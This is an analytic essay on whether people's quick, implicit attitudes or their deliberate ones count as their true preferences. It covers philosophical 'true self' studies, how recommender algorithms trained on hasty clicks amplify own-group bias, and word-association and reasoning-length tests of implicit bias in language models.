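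Mata and Vaz suggest that people discount their own quick reactions to protect an unprejudiced self-image. Their data don't fit this very well. If they were right, the gap between self and others should be wider for groups such as Black people than for terrorists, since disliking terrorists doesn't hurt anyone's self-image. But the gap was about the same for both. Another possible explanation is that people knew they had thought about their own slow answers but weren't sure whether strangers had. Judging "the most common answer" of a crowd is also different from judging one other person. The fast answers were still answers to a direct question, and for groups that people think it wrong to dislike, they were only 0.27 points less favorable than the slow ones, so this conflict is milder than Frank's.

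The result is compatible with an earlier research review by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman. *The True Self* reports that people see the true self as good in others as well as in themselves, and that even pessimists do so, as do people in countries as different as Russia, Singapore and Colombia. A person can think that her neighbor is good at heart without thinking that his careful answers show it best. Lee and Feldman did find a difference in degree. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the goodness of their own true selves at 82.8 and that of the average person at 71.8.

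### Do these intuitions track the self or the judge?

If people's intuitions about the true self reflected a fact about Mark, liberals and conservatives who read the same description of him should mostly agree. They could disagree because they fill in unstated details differently. A liberal might assume that attraction is hard to change and that religious beliefs come from one's church. But the students who read about Jim rated his feelings and beliefs almost identically in both stories and still disagreed about his true self. With 54 students, the study could have missed small differences, but the simplest explanation is that the students were partly reporting what they themselves thought good.

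Frankfurt's addict craves a drug but rejects the craving. Most readers agree that the craving isn't part of the addict's true self, and philosophers have taken this to support the view that an attitude is a person's own if they endorse it. Knobe (2024) challenges this view in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* by reversing the case. Sandra has a visceral aversion to heroin but wishes she didn't, because all her friends use it and she wants to fit in. People tend to see the aversion as part of her true self, even though she rejects it.

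He also offers a morally neutral case. Sandra keeps reading about one college subject late into the night, although she always concludes on reflection that she should focus on another. Knobe writes that most people think the unreflective desire comes from her true self, but he gives no figures for this case. If he is right, endorsement fails to explain the original intuition and, when morality is not involved, counts slightly against it.

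Levy has a separate reason for distrusting such intuitions. He suspects that people are good at judging actions that come from beliefs and desires but mistake implicit attitudes for hidden beliefs, though he does not test this. It is natural to say of Frank, "Whether he knows it or not, he must think women are worse," but that may be false.

One defense of the intuitions is that "true self" is partly an evaluative idea, like "real friend". Knobe notes that people treat other things the same way. If an academic paper contains one valuable idea and a lot of padding, readers will say the paper is really about that idea. On this reading, people aren't mistaken about Frank, but their answers still don't show how his mind works, because they combine a description of him with a judgment about what is good.

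Philosophers on both sides therefore lose some of the support they drew from their favorite examples. Nearly every reader thinks that addiction is bad and that Huck was right to protect Jim, so readers would probably side with the addict's resolve and Huck's sympathy whichever theory of the self was true. The regress objection and the dispute about patchiness are unaffected, because they don't depend on anyone's reaction to a story. The facts that each theory starts from are unaffected too. Frank rejects his doubt, and the doubt may or may not run through the rest of his life. Someone harmed by his shortlists who knew both of these things would learn little more from being told which attitude was Frank's own.

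The experiments suggest that if developers ask human raters to label a person's authentic attitudes, the labels may depend on the raters' politics. If the rates in the original study held, about 51 raters on a panel of 80 liberals and 20 conservatives would say that only his feelings are really his when judging the Mark who thinks homosexuality is wrong and is attracted to men. On a panel of 20 liberals and 80 conservatives, about 32 would. Developers could avoid this by recording whether Mark endorses each attitude and how widely it shows in his conduct, since raters can check those facts without agreeing about what is good.

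## What does an algorithm learn from choices people make automatically?

Suppose a recruitment site ranks applications for Frank with software trained on his past clicks. Since he opens men's files more often than women's, the software would put men nearer the top. This ranking gives Frank what he wants if he opens men's files because he thinks men are better engineers, but if he opens them because he is in a hurry, the software would keep favoring men on the basis of choices he made in haste.

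### Predicting a click and inferring a preference

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) distinguish predicting what people do from inferring the mental state behind it. They call it an inversion problem when someone has to infer a preference or judgment from behavior that reflects it imperfectly.

They compare inferring preferences from clicks to using sonar. A submarine commander can't see the rocks ahead and knows only how long a sound takes to come back. She needs physics to turn that time into a distance, because the speed of sound depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. A developer likewise needs a theory to get from clicks to preferences, but this is easier to overlook because it is natural to assume people click on what they want.

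The problem extends beyond recommendations to software that reads X-rays, which developers usually train on radiologists' diagnoses. Radiologists may make up to 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, according to research that Kleinberg and colleagues cite. Software that predicts their diagnoses will reproduce the mistakes they make when tired along with their expertise. To correct for fatigue, a developer would need to know how long each radiologist had been working, which the training data typically don't include.

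More data of the same kind, such as another million of Frank's clicks, could let the recruitment site predict his behavior very precisely, but wouldn't show whether he approves of it.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that the logs also record far more quick reactions than deliberate choices, and that the quick reactions are more consistent and so easier to predict. A user may scroll past three hundred posts for each comment she writes. A developer who picks the most accurate model will therefore tend to pick one that is good at predicting quick reactions. Lerman doesn't measure the size of this imbalance, but it very likely exists.

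### A model of biased clicks

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, apply this idea to own-group bias, which means favoring people, or content from people, of one's own group. In their model, each item has a utility u for the user. The variable g is 1 if the item comes from someone in another group and 0 if it comes from someone in the user's own group. The bias, b, is larger when the user chooses quickly. The probability of a click is then

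P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − bg)))

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose b is 0.1 for slow choices and 0.4 for fast ones:

| Utility of the item | Own-group item | Out-group item, slow choice | Out-group item, fast choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| u = 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| u = −1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The first row shows the intended effect. The user would get the same utility from all three items, but software trained on her fast clicks would rank the item from the out-group well below the one from her own group.

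In the second row, the bias makes her more likely to click on out-group content, because the formula multiplies utility by a number below 1, which moves it toward zero whether it is positive or negative. That makes sense if the bias represents paying less attention to out-group content, but not if it represents a penalty. This matters because people reject most of what they see. Participants in the movie experiments described below chose fewer than one movie in five, which corresponds to a utility of about −1.5. Taken literally, the formula predicts that hurried people would choose more out-group movies. Subtracting the bias from utility, as u − bg, would avoid this. With b = 0.4, the probabilities would be 0.65 for u = 1 and 0.20 for u = −1.

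Agan and colleagues also point out that software can spread a bias from one user to another. Suppose half of a site's users click on 30 percent of out-group posts and the other half on 20 percent, while everyone clicks on 30 percent of own-group posts. Software that can't tell the two kinds of user apart will predict 25 percent for out-group posts and rank them below own-group posts for everyone, including the users who treated both groups alike.

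### Choosing movies in a hurry

Agan and colleagues tested whether haste increases bias by asking people to pick four movies from a list of 42 and promising them a link to watch one. Each movie came with a real review and the name of a person who supposedly recommended it, such as Darnell P. or Meredith H. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the quality of the movies couldn't explain a preference for some names over others.

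The researchers showed about half the participants a clock that counted down in milliseconds and told them they had five minutes, which was "not much time". The others had 15 minutes and a slower clock. The first experiment had 981 participants, with a racial makeup similar to that of the United States, and the second had 753 white men.

The researchers then used the choices to train software that ranked the movies. The table gives the share of displayed movies that participants chose, and how many slots higher the software placed own-group movies on average:

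| Experiment and condition | Own-group movies chosen | Out-group movies chosen | Difference (points) | Ranking advantage (slots) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1, unrushed | 19.1% | 18.2% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 1, rushed | 19.4% | 16.4% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 2, unrushed | 13.2% | 12.4% | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 2, rushed | 13.2% | 12.7% | 0.5 | 3.3 |

These numbers come from the paper's regression results, which disagree with its text in places. The text gives the unrushed difference in the first experiment as 1.4 points, while the regression results give 0.9. The text also describes the rushed difference in the second experiment, 0.5 points, as 12 percent of the rate for out-group movies, but it is about 4 percent. That error matters because 12 percent would be twice the unrushed figure of 6 percent, as the theory predicts, while 4 percent is below it.

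The theory is about the difference between the two conditions, so a test should measure that difference. In the first experiment, rushing people increased the own-group advantage by 2.1 points (95 percent interval 0.1 to 4.1). In the second, it changed the advantage by −0.3 points (−2.7 to 2.1). Averaging the two, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an increase of 1.1 points (−0.4 to 2.6). The choices therefore give some support to the idea that haste increases bias, but most of that support comes from the first experiment, where the result was barely statistically significant.

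The time pressure may have been too weak. Rushed participants in the first experiment took 3.8 minutes on average, so most were in no danger of running out of time, and unrushed participants took only 5.7 minutes. The definition of a group could also have hidden an effect. Agan and colleagues counted a recommender as own-group if they shared the participant's race or gender. A white man's own-group therefore included Black men and white women, and his out-group included only women with Black or Hispanic names. As a result, about 85 percent of the movies in the second experiment counted as own-group.

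Even a clear effect of haste would not show that the participants disavowed their choices. A recommender's name could be a reasonable, if crude, clue to whether the participant will like the movie. Agan and colleagues reply that such a clue should also have influenced unrushed participants, but didn't. But someone with 15 minutes can read the review, and so has less use for the clue. The researchers would have learned more by showing participants how the names had affected their choices and asking whether they minded.

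### Why the rankings look more biased than the choices

The ranking software was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. To predict whether a person would choose a movie, it used ten features, including the movie's rating, the person's favorite genre, and the race and gender of both the person and the recommender. Agan and colleagues trained one version on 70 percent of the rushed participants and another on 70 percent of the unrushed ones. Both versions then ranked movies for the same remaining participants.

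In both experiments, the version trained on rushed choices favored own-group movies more, by 1.7 slots in the first and 1.4 in the second. Both differences were statistically significant, even though the choices themselves showed no effect of haste in the second experiment.

According to Agan and colleagues, the contrast arises because a prediction averages over many choices. In a simulation, they gave own-group items a click rate one percentage point higher than out-group items, along with variation that the software could predict and much more that it couldn't. With these settings, a random own-group item has a higher click rate than a random out-group item about 55 percent of the time. But it has a higher predicted click rate about 76 percent of the time, because the prediction leaves out the unpredictable variation that often puts the out-group item ahead. A slight preference in people's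 behavior can thus become a marked one in a ranked list.

That explains how rankings can magnify a bias, but it doesn't make a ranking better evidence that people are biased. Software fitted to a sample of clicks reproduces any gap between the groups in that sample, even one that arose by chance. It also removes most of the noise a researcher would use to judge whether the gap might be due to chance. In the simulation, the predictions vary only about a fifth as much as the clicks. If the two groups had identical true click rates, a standard test on the predictions would still find a significant difference about 70 percent of the time, rather than the 5 percent it should. Testing the software on new users, as Agan and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because the predictions for those users contain the same accidental gap.

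The rankings show that these particular programs favored own-group movies. To find out whether rushed choices generally produce more biased programs, the researchers would need to repeat the training with new groups of participants.

In the second experiment, rushed participants favored own-group movies slightly less than unrushed participants did, yet software trained on the rushed choices favored those movies more than software trained on the unrushed ones. Averaging can make a gap more visible but wouldn't normally change which of two gaps is larger. Haste may have made the rankings more biased, without making the participants more biased, by reducing their attention to things like genre. The software would then have predicted similar click rates for most movies, so even a small penalty for a name would have dropped a movie below many others.

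A third experiment tested what happens when people choose from a biased list. Agan and colleagues recruited 757 white men, rushed them all, and showed half the movies in random order. The other half saw a list ordered by the software trained on rushed choices from the second experiment, and this list put own-group movies about 8 slots higher. The biased order raised the own-group advantage in choices by 3.5 percentage points, probably because people pick from what they see first. If a platform then trained its software on those choices, the new data would contain more apparent evidence that users prefer their own group. Lerman describes such feedback loops as one reason small biases grow.

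### The experiments registered in 2025

The National Bureau of Economic Research lists only the 2023 working paper by Agan and colleagues, but the team has planned new movie experiments. In May 2025, Agan registered a plan for one experiment with 1,600 people, and by July 11 had limited it to white men. A week later, Agan's registry entry *Automating Automaticity* (2025) described two experiments with 1,600 people each. Rushed participants have five minutes in one and one minute in the other, because the researchers do not know how rushed people must be before they choose automatically.

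That change is sensible, given how little time pressure the original participants were under. The main outcome is now explicitly the difference between conditions. Each experiment is designed to detect a difference of at least 2.1 percentage points, the same size as the effect in the first original experiment. If the researchers used the conventional standard of an 80 percent chance of detection, each new experiment would detect a true effect close to the combined estimate of 1.1 points only about 30 percent of the time. The July 2025 entry reports no results.

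### Two rankings on Facebook

Agan and colleagues also audited two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed ranks posts, mostly from people the user already knows, while People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, users said they put more thought into adding a friend than into reacting to a post. The gap was modest, at 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index of deliberation. The researchers therefore expected more own-group bias in News Feed.

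In 2020, researchers interviewed 662 American Facebook users over video while the users shared their screens. The users went through the first 60 posts in their feeds and rated how much they wanted to see each post from a person, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). An interviewer noted each poster's apparent race. Of these users, 436 also rated their first 60 friend suggestions in the same way. The researchers repeated the study with about 200 people in India, where they defined groups by religion.

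The table shows how many slots higher own-group items appeared than out-group items with the same user rating. The ranges are 95 percent intervals, and the reweighted figures are for the sample weighted to match the US population in gender, race, age and education.

| Sample | News Feed | People You May Know |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 1.19 (0.78 to 1.60) | −0.24 (−0.66 to 0.19) |
| United States, reweighted | 1.19 (0.38 to 2.01) | 0.35 (−0.52 to 1.23) |
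| India | 1.11 (0.33 to 1.89) | 0.15 (−0.53 to 0.83) |

News Feed ranked a post higher when the poster was the same race as the user, by about as much as if the user's own interest in the post had been 0.7 standard deviations greater. Yet users said they wanted to see posts from both racial groups about equally. This is the best evidence in the paper that a real platform's ranking can differ from what its users say they want.

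The evidence that friend suggestions are free of bias is weaker. The American estimate rules out any sizable bias among the participants, who were mostly young women and about 40 percent Asian. But after reweighting, the interval includes a bias as large as News Feed's. In India, the estimates for the two algorithms differ by almost a full slot, but that difference could be due to chance.

An audit of the first 60 items also can't detect bias in how Facebook chooses those 60. For friend suggestions, that choice may matter more than the order, since the pool of possible friends is very large.

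### Is automaticity the reason?

Kleinberg and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the audit, attribute News Feed's bias partly to automatic behavior. They cite the results of the movie experiments and the absence of a similar bias in friend suggestions. But the News Feed and friend suggestion algorithms differ in many other ways.

News Feed has a record of each user's contact with each friend. People tend to have more close friends of their own race, so an algorithm that favored close friends would favor own-group posts even if users considered every click carefully. Agan and colleagues checked whether family members explained the gap and still found one of 1.16 slots among posts from people outside the family, but that check doesn't exclude close friends.

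Friend suggestions probably depend heavily on mutual friends. In the American data, suggested people from other groups had an average of 24.4 mutual friends with the user, compared with 21.9 for suggested people from the user's own group. The extra mutual friends could have moved people from other groups up the list and hidden a bias against them.

The audit's ratings are not comparable either. For News Feed, users rated how much they wanted to see each post, but for People You May Know, they rated how familiar they were with each suggested friend. People can know someone well without wanting them as a friend. Own-group and out-group suggestions had almost identical positions even before adjusting for familiarity, so the adjustment isn't hiding a large gap. But nobody asked users which of the suggested people they wanted as friends.

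The difference between the questions also weakens one of the paper's replies to skeptics. Users might have claimed to want out-group posts to seem unprejudiced. Agan and colleagues answer that the same motive should have affected users' answers about friend suggestions, where no bias appeared. But users might be embarrassed to admit that they don't want to hear from someone, and not recognizing someone isn't embarrassing in that way. A better reply is that users had little reason to suspect the study was about race. When the researchers asked 50 of them what they thought its purpose was, none mentioned race.

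There is little direct evidence that users behaved in a biased way on News Feed. About 100 users showed their ten most recent reactions or comments, and 59.9 percent were on posts by members of their own group. Agan and colleagues contrast this with 44.7 percent of the posts that users most wanted to see. But 60.1 percent of posts from people in the audited feeds came from the user's own group. By that comparison, users engaged with own-group posts roughly in proportion to how often they encountered them. The figures come from different sets of users and posts, so they don't settle whether users' behavior was biased.

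The audits therefore show a gap between Facebook's ranking and its users' stated wishes, but they don't show that quick choices caused it. To test that, a platform could train two versions of the same feed, one on quick behavior such as hovering and the other on slower behavior such as writing comments, and compare their rankings.

### Calling the slow choice a preference

Agan and colleagues call people's deliberate choices their "preferences" for convenience, and acknowledge that there is no definitive way to know what someone truly prefers. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar concession. The convention fits the view that a person's own attitudes are the ones she endorses, but nothing in the data requires it. On a care-based view of the self, a lasting pattern in her clicks could be as much her own as her ratings are.

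Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that quick responses can be better than slower ones when people have had plenty of practice in a predictable environment. Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025) found that automatic evaluations draw on more sophisticated computation than psychologists had assumed, including learning based on a model of the environment. They conclude that automatic processes may not be inherently more prone to error.

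Suppose a user rates her brother's fishing photos 2 out of 7 but looks at every one. She may be clicking mindlessly, or she may enjoy the photos more than she realizes. The convention treats her rating as her preference in both cases. The convention is easier to defend for racial bias, because many people would object to a ranking that favored their own race even if it matched their clicks. But that defense depends on a moral standard those people accept and has little to do with how quickly they click.

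### Correcting for the gap

A developer who accepts the convention can correct a ranking fairly simply. Agan and colleagues propose that a platform survey a small sample of users about items for which it also has click data. The platform can then train a second model to predict the gap between what people say they want and what they click on, using features such as a post's topic and author. Finally, it adds the predicted gap to the predicted click rate for every item, including items nobody rated.

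Suppose users say they want to see 31 percent of posts from each group, but click on 30 percent of own-group posts and 24 percent of out-group posts. The correction is 1 point for own-group posts and 7 points for out-group posts. Two new posts come in:

| New post | Predicted click rate | Correction | Corrected score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From an own-group friend | 32% | +1 | 33% |
| From an out-group friend | 28% | +7 | 35% |

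The out-group friend's post now comes first. The platform doesn't need to ask about every post, because the second model applies what it learned from the sample to similar posts. The platform also doesn't need to decide in advance which groups matter, because if the software can infer a person's group well enough to penalize it, the same features can be used to predict the penalty.

The correction depends on the survey answers being right. The predicted click rate plus the predicted gap is roughly a prediction of what people would say they want, so clicks no longer independently determine what counts as a preference and mainly allow the survey to be smaller. If users say they want more posts about local politics but never read them, the platform will treat their neglect as a bias and show them more. They might want that on reflection, or they might just like to think of themselves as people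 who follow local politics.

Ratings and clicks also have to be on the same scale. In the American audit, Black users tended to give higher ratings than others, so Agan and colleagues measured each rating against the user's own average. That removes differences in how people use the scale, but also any real differences in how much they like their feeds overall.

### Why two biased behaviors can't fix the unbiased level

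For platforms that have no survey, Agan and colleagues suggest comparing two behaviors, one more automatic than the other. If users favor their own group more when hovering over posts than when commenting, the difference may indicate where automatic bias influences behavior. The platform could then extrapolate to what users would do if they deliberated fully.

The difficulty is that there are more unknowns than measurements. Take the out-group item from the earlier example, with click probabilities of 0.65 for the fast behavior and 0.71 for the slow one. These correspond to values of 0.6 and 0.9 for u(1 − b). The platform wants to know the utility, u, but several answers fit both measurements exactly:

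| Utility of the item | Bias in the fast behavior | Bias in the slow behavior |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Another million clicks would make the 0.6 and 0.9 more precise but wouldn't help the platform choose between the rows. The platform could assume that the slow behavior is unbiased, which selects the first row. Or it could assume that users value this item as much as a similar one from their own group, for which the click rate reveals the utility directly. But the platform was trying to find out whether users value the two equally.

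A third measurement helps only with a further assumption about how the own-group advantage changes with automaticity. Suppose that survey measures of automaticity rate hovering at 6 and commenting at 4, where 0 means full deliberation. The own-group advantage is 12 points for hovering and 9 for commenting. A straight line through these two figures leaves an advantage of 3 points at full deliberation, which the platform would have to accept as a preference. If the relationship flattens out below 4, the remaining advantage could be 8 points, and if it gets steeper, there could be none. Kleinberg and colleagues say that data can't settle what happens outside the range of automaticity the platform has observed. Developers need a mathematical theory of automatic behavior for that, and psychologists have mostly not provided one.

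### Any behavior fits any preference

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which specifies how good each action is for the person in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior and has to infer both components.

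Their first theorem is that for any behavior and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behavior when given that reward function. To prove this, they use a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behavior, so it fits every reward function equally well.

For example, at least three accounts fit Frank's habit of opening men's applications:

1. He wants to treat women fairly, but he makes biased choices when he is in a hurry.
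2. He wants to favor men, and he does so without error.
3. He wants to favor women, and he reliably does the opposite of what he wants.

Most people would dismiss the third account as absurd, but Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, gives little reason to reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. They show that reversing both components adds almost nothing to this length, because a programmer only has to insert two minus signs. An account on which Frank wants the opposite of what he seems to want, and always fails to get it, is therefore about as simple as the account it reverses.

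The second account does even better on simplicity. A program can describe it by listing what Frank does and adding that he wants to do exactly that. The first account needs extra detail about when haste affects him and how much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic accounts of human bias are nearly always more complicated than this kind of shortcut, though they offer this as a conjecture. If they are right, a developer who relied on simplicity alone would tend to conclude that people want whatever they do.

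The results apply to an observer who assumes nothing about how people make decisions, but in practice researchers always assume something. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, in which researchers infer preferences from behavior by assuming that people try to get what they want. In both fields, several reward functions can explain the same choices, but the assumption is often good enough. Google used 110 million trips to estimate how drivers weigh traffic, distance and scenery, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent, though drivers have little reason to disavow a preference for faster roads.

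Researchers can also infer a bias if they have an accurate account of how it produces behavior. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes how to estimate from people's actions what they tend to overlook when they plan. An older example comes from search engines, where people click on results near the top of the page even when a lower one would suit them better. Researchers confirmed this by tracking eye movements, and developers then built rankings that gave less credit to clicks at the top. The eye tracking provided evidence about attention that didn't come from the clicks, and almost nobody thinks that a user really prefers a page because it is first on the list.

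It is much less obvious what to assume about Frank. Asking him doesn't avoid the difficulty, because his answer is also behavior. It is evidence of what he wants only if we assume that people usually know and report what they want, at least when they have time to think and no reason to lie. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They note that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must already share many of these assumptions. That makes it reasonable for the recruitment site to give more weight to what Frank says after rereading Elena's file than to what he clicked in the first few seconds. But its developers have to choose that rule themselves, because they can't derive it from click data, however much they collect.

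They could also involve Frank in the choice. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, suggest that algorithms could help people bring their judgments and principles into line with each other. The site might show Frank that he opens 60 percent of men's files and 40 percent of equally qualified women's, and ask whether he wants the next ranking to continue the pattern.

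## Do language models reproduce associations that they disavow?

The text used to train a language model contains people's opinions as well as their habits, and the two can conflict in what the model writes. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) describes an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 fill in sentences such as "X are nurses as Y are surgeons". The model tended to write that women are nurses as men are surgeons, but when the researchers asked it to judge the completed sentences, it labeled them as wrong.

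GPT-3.5 disavowed the stereotype in the limited sense that it rejected in words what it had just produced. It is unclear whether a model can sincerely reject anything.

### How training can separate statements from associations

If writers usually call an unnamed engineer "he", a model that learns to predict their words will do so too, without any programmer writing a rule for it. Johnson (2020), in *Algorithmic Bias*, argues that biases in people and in programs can both emerge like this, from seemingly innocuous ways of processing information, which makes them hard to notice, reduce or evaluate.

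In post-training, raters mark down answers that agree that women make worse engineers. Training makes such answers less likely, so the model reliably rejects the statement. But the raters probably saw few requests to pair names with words, so post-training may leave the model's behavior on those requests largely unchanged.

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare this to a society that teaches people egalitarian principles without removing their older associations. They offer it as a hypothesis because they could not examine the inner workings of many of the models they tested, which were proprietary.

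### The Word Association Test

GPT-4 did well on the usual tests of bias. When a question didn't contain enough information to single out a member of one group, GPT-4 correctly indicated this 98 percent of the time. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

Bai and colleagues therefore designed a less direct test, based on the IAT. The prompt gives the model two names or group labels, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words. Half the words might relate to home and half to work. The model has to write one of the names after each word.

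The score adds the share of home words paired with Julia to the share of work words paired with Ben, and subtracts 1. If the model gives Julia 3 of 7 home words and Ben 5 of 7 work words, the score is

3/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.14

A score of 1 means that every pairing fits the stereotype, 0 means no overall tendency, and −1 means that every pairing goes against it. (The formula printed in the article divides by the number of words each name received, which gives 0.16 here.)

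In one response, GPT-4 paired five of seven humanities subjects with "girl" and five of seven sciences with "boy", for a score of 0.43. In another, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", for a score of 1.

The score reflects how consistently a model makes a choice, not how strongly it associates two things. If a model picks the stereotypical name for each word with a probability of 0.6, its average score will be 0.2. With the same underlying probabilities, it will score 1 if it always picks the more probable name. Rankings can similarly magnify a small gap in clicks.

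The researchers tested eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. All are now several generations old. The 21 stereotypes came from IATs on race, gender, religion and health. Bias was strongest overall on race, followed by gender, health and religion. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores.

Bai and colleagues report bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but their supplementary results show consistent bias for only 15 to 17 in each of four versions of the test. The high scores for race come mostly from tests that use the words "black" and "white", which have connotations unrelated to people, as in "a black mood". When surnames represented the groups, the average score for African Americans was slightly below zero in all four versions. This makes the color words a doubtful measure of how a model treats Black people.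 The models may still be racially biased, because a surname like Johnson is a weak sign of race.

Other researchers have since used the test on other groups. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that models showed no bias when asked explicitly but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

### Do the associations predict decisions?

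Word lists matter mainly if they help predict how a model will treat people. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote a matching Relative Decision Test, in which the model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns each a role. For example, it writes about Julia and Ben, a married couple, and suggests who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. In a hiring version, it recommends one candidate for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job.

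The table gives some of GPT-4's results from the first version of each test. An unbiased model would make the stereotypical decision half the time.

| Stereotype | Association score | Stereotypical decisions |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Black" and "white" with unpleasant and pleasant words | 1.00 | 84% |
| Disability | 1.00 | 56% |
| Gender and career | 0.76 | 86% |
| Gender and science | 0.68 | 76% |
| Age | 0.68 | 86% |
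| "Black" and "white" with weapons and harmless objects | 0.66 | 40% |
| Islam | 0.31 | 62% |
| African American names | 0.00 | 84% |
| Sexual orientation | −0.13 | 46% |

The decision figures each come from at most 50 runs, so most have a margin of error of 10 to 15 percentage points. Even with this uncertainty, the association score poorly predicts which decisions will be biased. With African American names, GPT-4 showed no association but gave the Black candidate the lower-status job 84 percent of the time. Across all 21 stereotypes, GPT-4's association and decision scores correlate at about −0.1, which is indistinguishable from zero.

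Bai and colleagues nevertheless report that associations predict decisions. For that analysis, they gave GPT-4 both tasks in a single prompt and compared the results of 617 responses. They found

log-odds of a biased decision = 0.457 + 0.986 × association score

By this formula, GPT-4's chance of making a biased decision was 61 percent when its association score was 0 and 81 percent when it was 1. (The article describes the increase in chance as about 2.68 per point, but 2.68 is the factor by which the odds increase.) When Bai and colleagues averaged these responses by stereotype, the correlation between associations and decisions was 0.65.

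Putting both tasks in a single prompt may explain much of the difference between 0.65 and −0.1. GPT-4's list was still in its context when it made the decision, and language models tend to continue patterns already in the text, so having just written "wedding – Julia" may itself lead the model to give Julia the wedding workshop. The two tasks were also nearly the same question, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far the result applies to real uses. Testing whether associations predict decisions would require running the two tasks in separate conversations.

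The hiring results are the most worrying part of the study, and they don't depend on that correlation. But they came from making the model compare two people. GPT-4 was less biased when it answered yes or no about one person at a time, recommending science to female students about 91 percent of the time and humanities 100 percent of the time. The comparison is realistic, since employers often have to choose between candidates. But because one candidate has to get the better job each time, a slight preference for one name can decide nearly every case.

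### Giving people the model's test

A high score on the Word Association Test might indicate that a model has automatic associations like a person's. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) tested this comparison by giving people the same kind of task.

Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch with many words from migrants' languages, such as *doekoe* for money. In an ordinary IAT, 83 Dutch participants strongly associated Straattaal words with names like Samira and standard Dutch words with names like Laura (average score 0.99). Seven language models took the Word Association Test with a longer list of words. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, while Qwen3-30B scored only 0.05.

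The researchers then gave a version of the models' test to 40 other people, who could take their time. Their average score was 0.84. In 100 of the 160 tests they completed, they gave every Straattaal word to the name associated with migration and every standard word to the other name. They had apparently noticed the two categories and sorted the words deliberately. The researchers conclude that, at least for people, this test is an indirect measure of explicit attitudes.

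The word-sorting task may not measure an attitude here. Someone who knows that Straattaal developed among young people from migrant families can sort the words correctly without thinking less of anyone.

Oldenhof and colleagues also had people and models rate the two varieties directly. People's IAT scores correlated only weakly with their ratings (0.19), but the models' association scores correlated more strongly with the models' own ratings (0.58). One explanation the researchers consider is that models don't separate automatic from controlled processing, so both tests draw on the same learned associations.

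That may be right, but the two correlations compare different things. The 0.19 is across individual people, nearly all of whom knew the stereotype. The 0.58 is across seven models under three sets of instructions, and the models differed in how well they knew Straattaal. A model that hardly knows the words will score low on both tests, which raises the correlation whether or not models have two kinds of processing.

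### Measuring effort instead of word choice

The IAT measures how long people take to respond, while the Word Association Test records only which words a model chooses. Lee and Lai looked for a measure closer to response time in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The length of this reasoning is a rough measure of how much computation an answer took.

The researchers told a model to classify men's names as "career" and women's names as "family", and then gave it one name, such as Steve. They also ran the test with the rule reversed. They repeated this with ten pairs of categories and five models, and compared the average length of the models' reasoning under the two rules.

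OpenAI's o3-mini used about 53 percent more reasoning when the rule went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B showed the same pattern on most tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also showed it on the tests of flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, and young and old people, but on race and gender it used more reasoning when the rule matched the stereotype.

Claude often recognized what the researchers were doing. It used the abbreviation "IAT" in about 16 percent of its reasoning and discussed the task's relevance to bias in 88 percent, compared with less than 4 percent for the other models whose reasoning the researchers could read. But this doesn't fully explain the reversal, because Claude mentioned the IAT more often under the rule that went against the stereotype, where its reasoning was shorter.

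This is a better analogy to the IAT than a word list is, but an important difference is that people taking the IAT have to respond as fast as they can, which leaves them little time to correct a first reaction, while the models had no such limit. A model may write more about an unusual rule to double-check that it has understood it, which is closer to deliberation than to an automatic response. That would also explain why the effect appears for insects and flowers, where nobody has an egalitarian principle to violate. Lee and Lai suggest repeating the test with a strict limit on reasoning.

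### Associations, self-reports and choices

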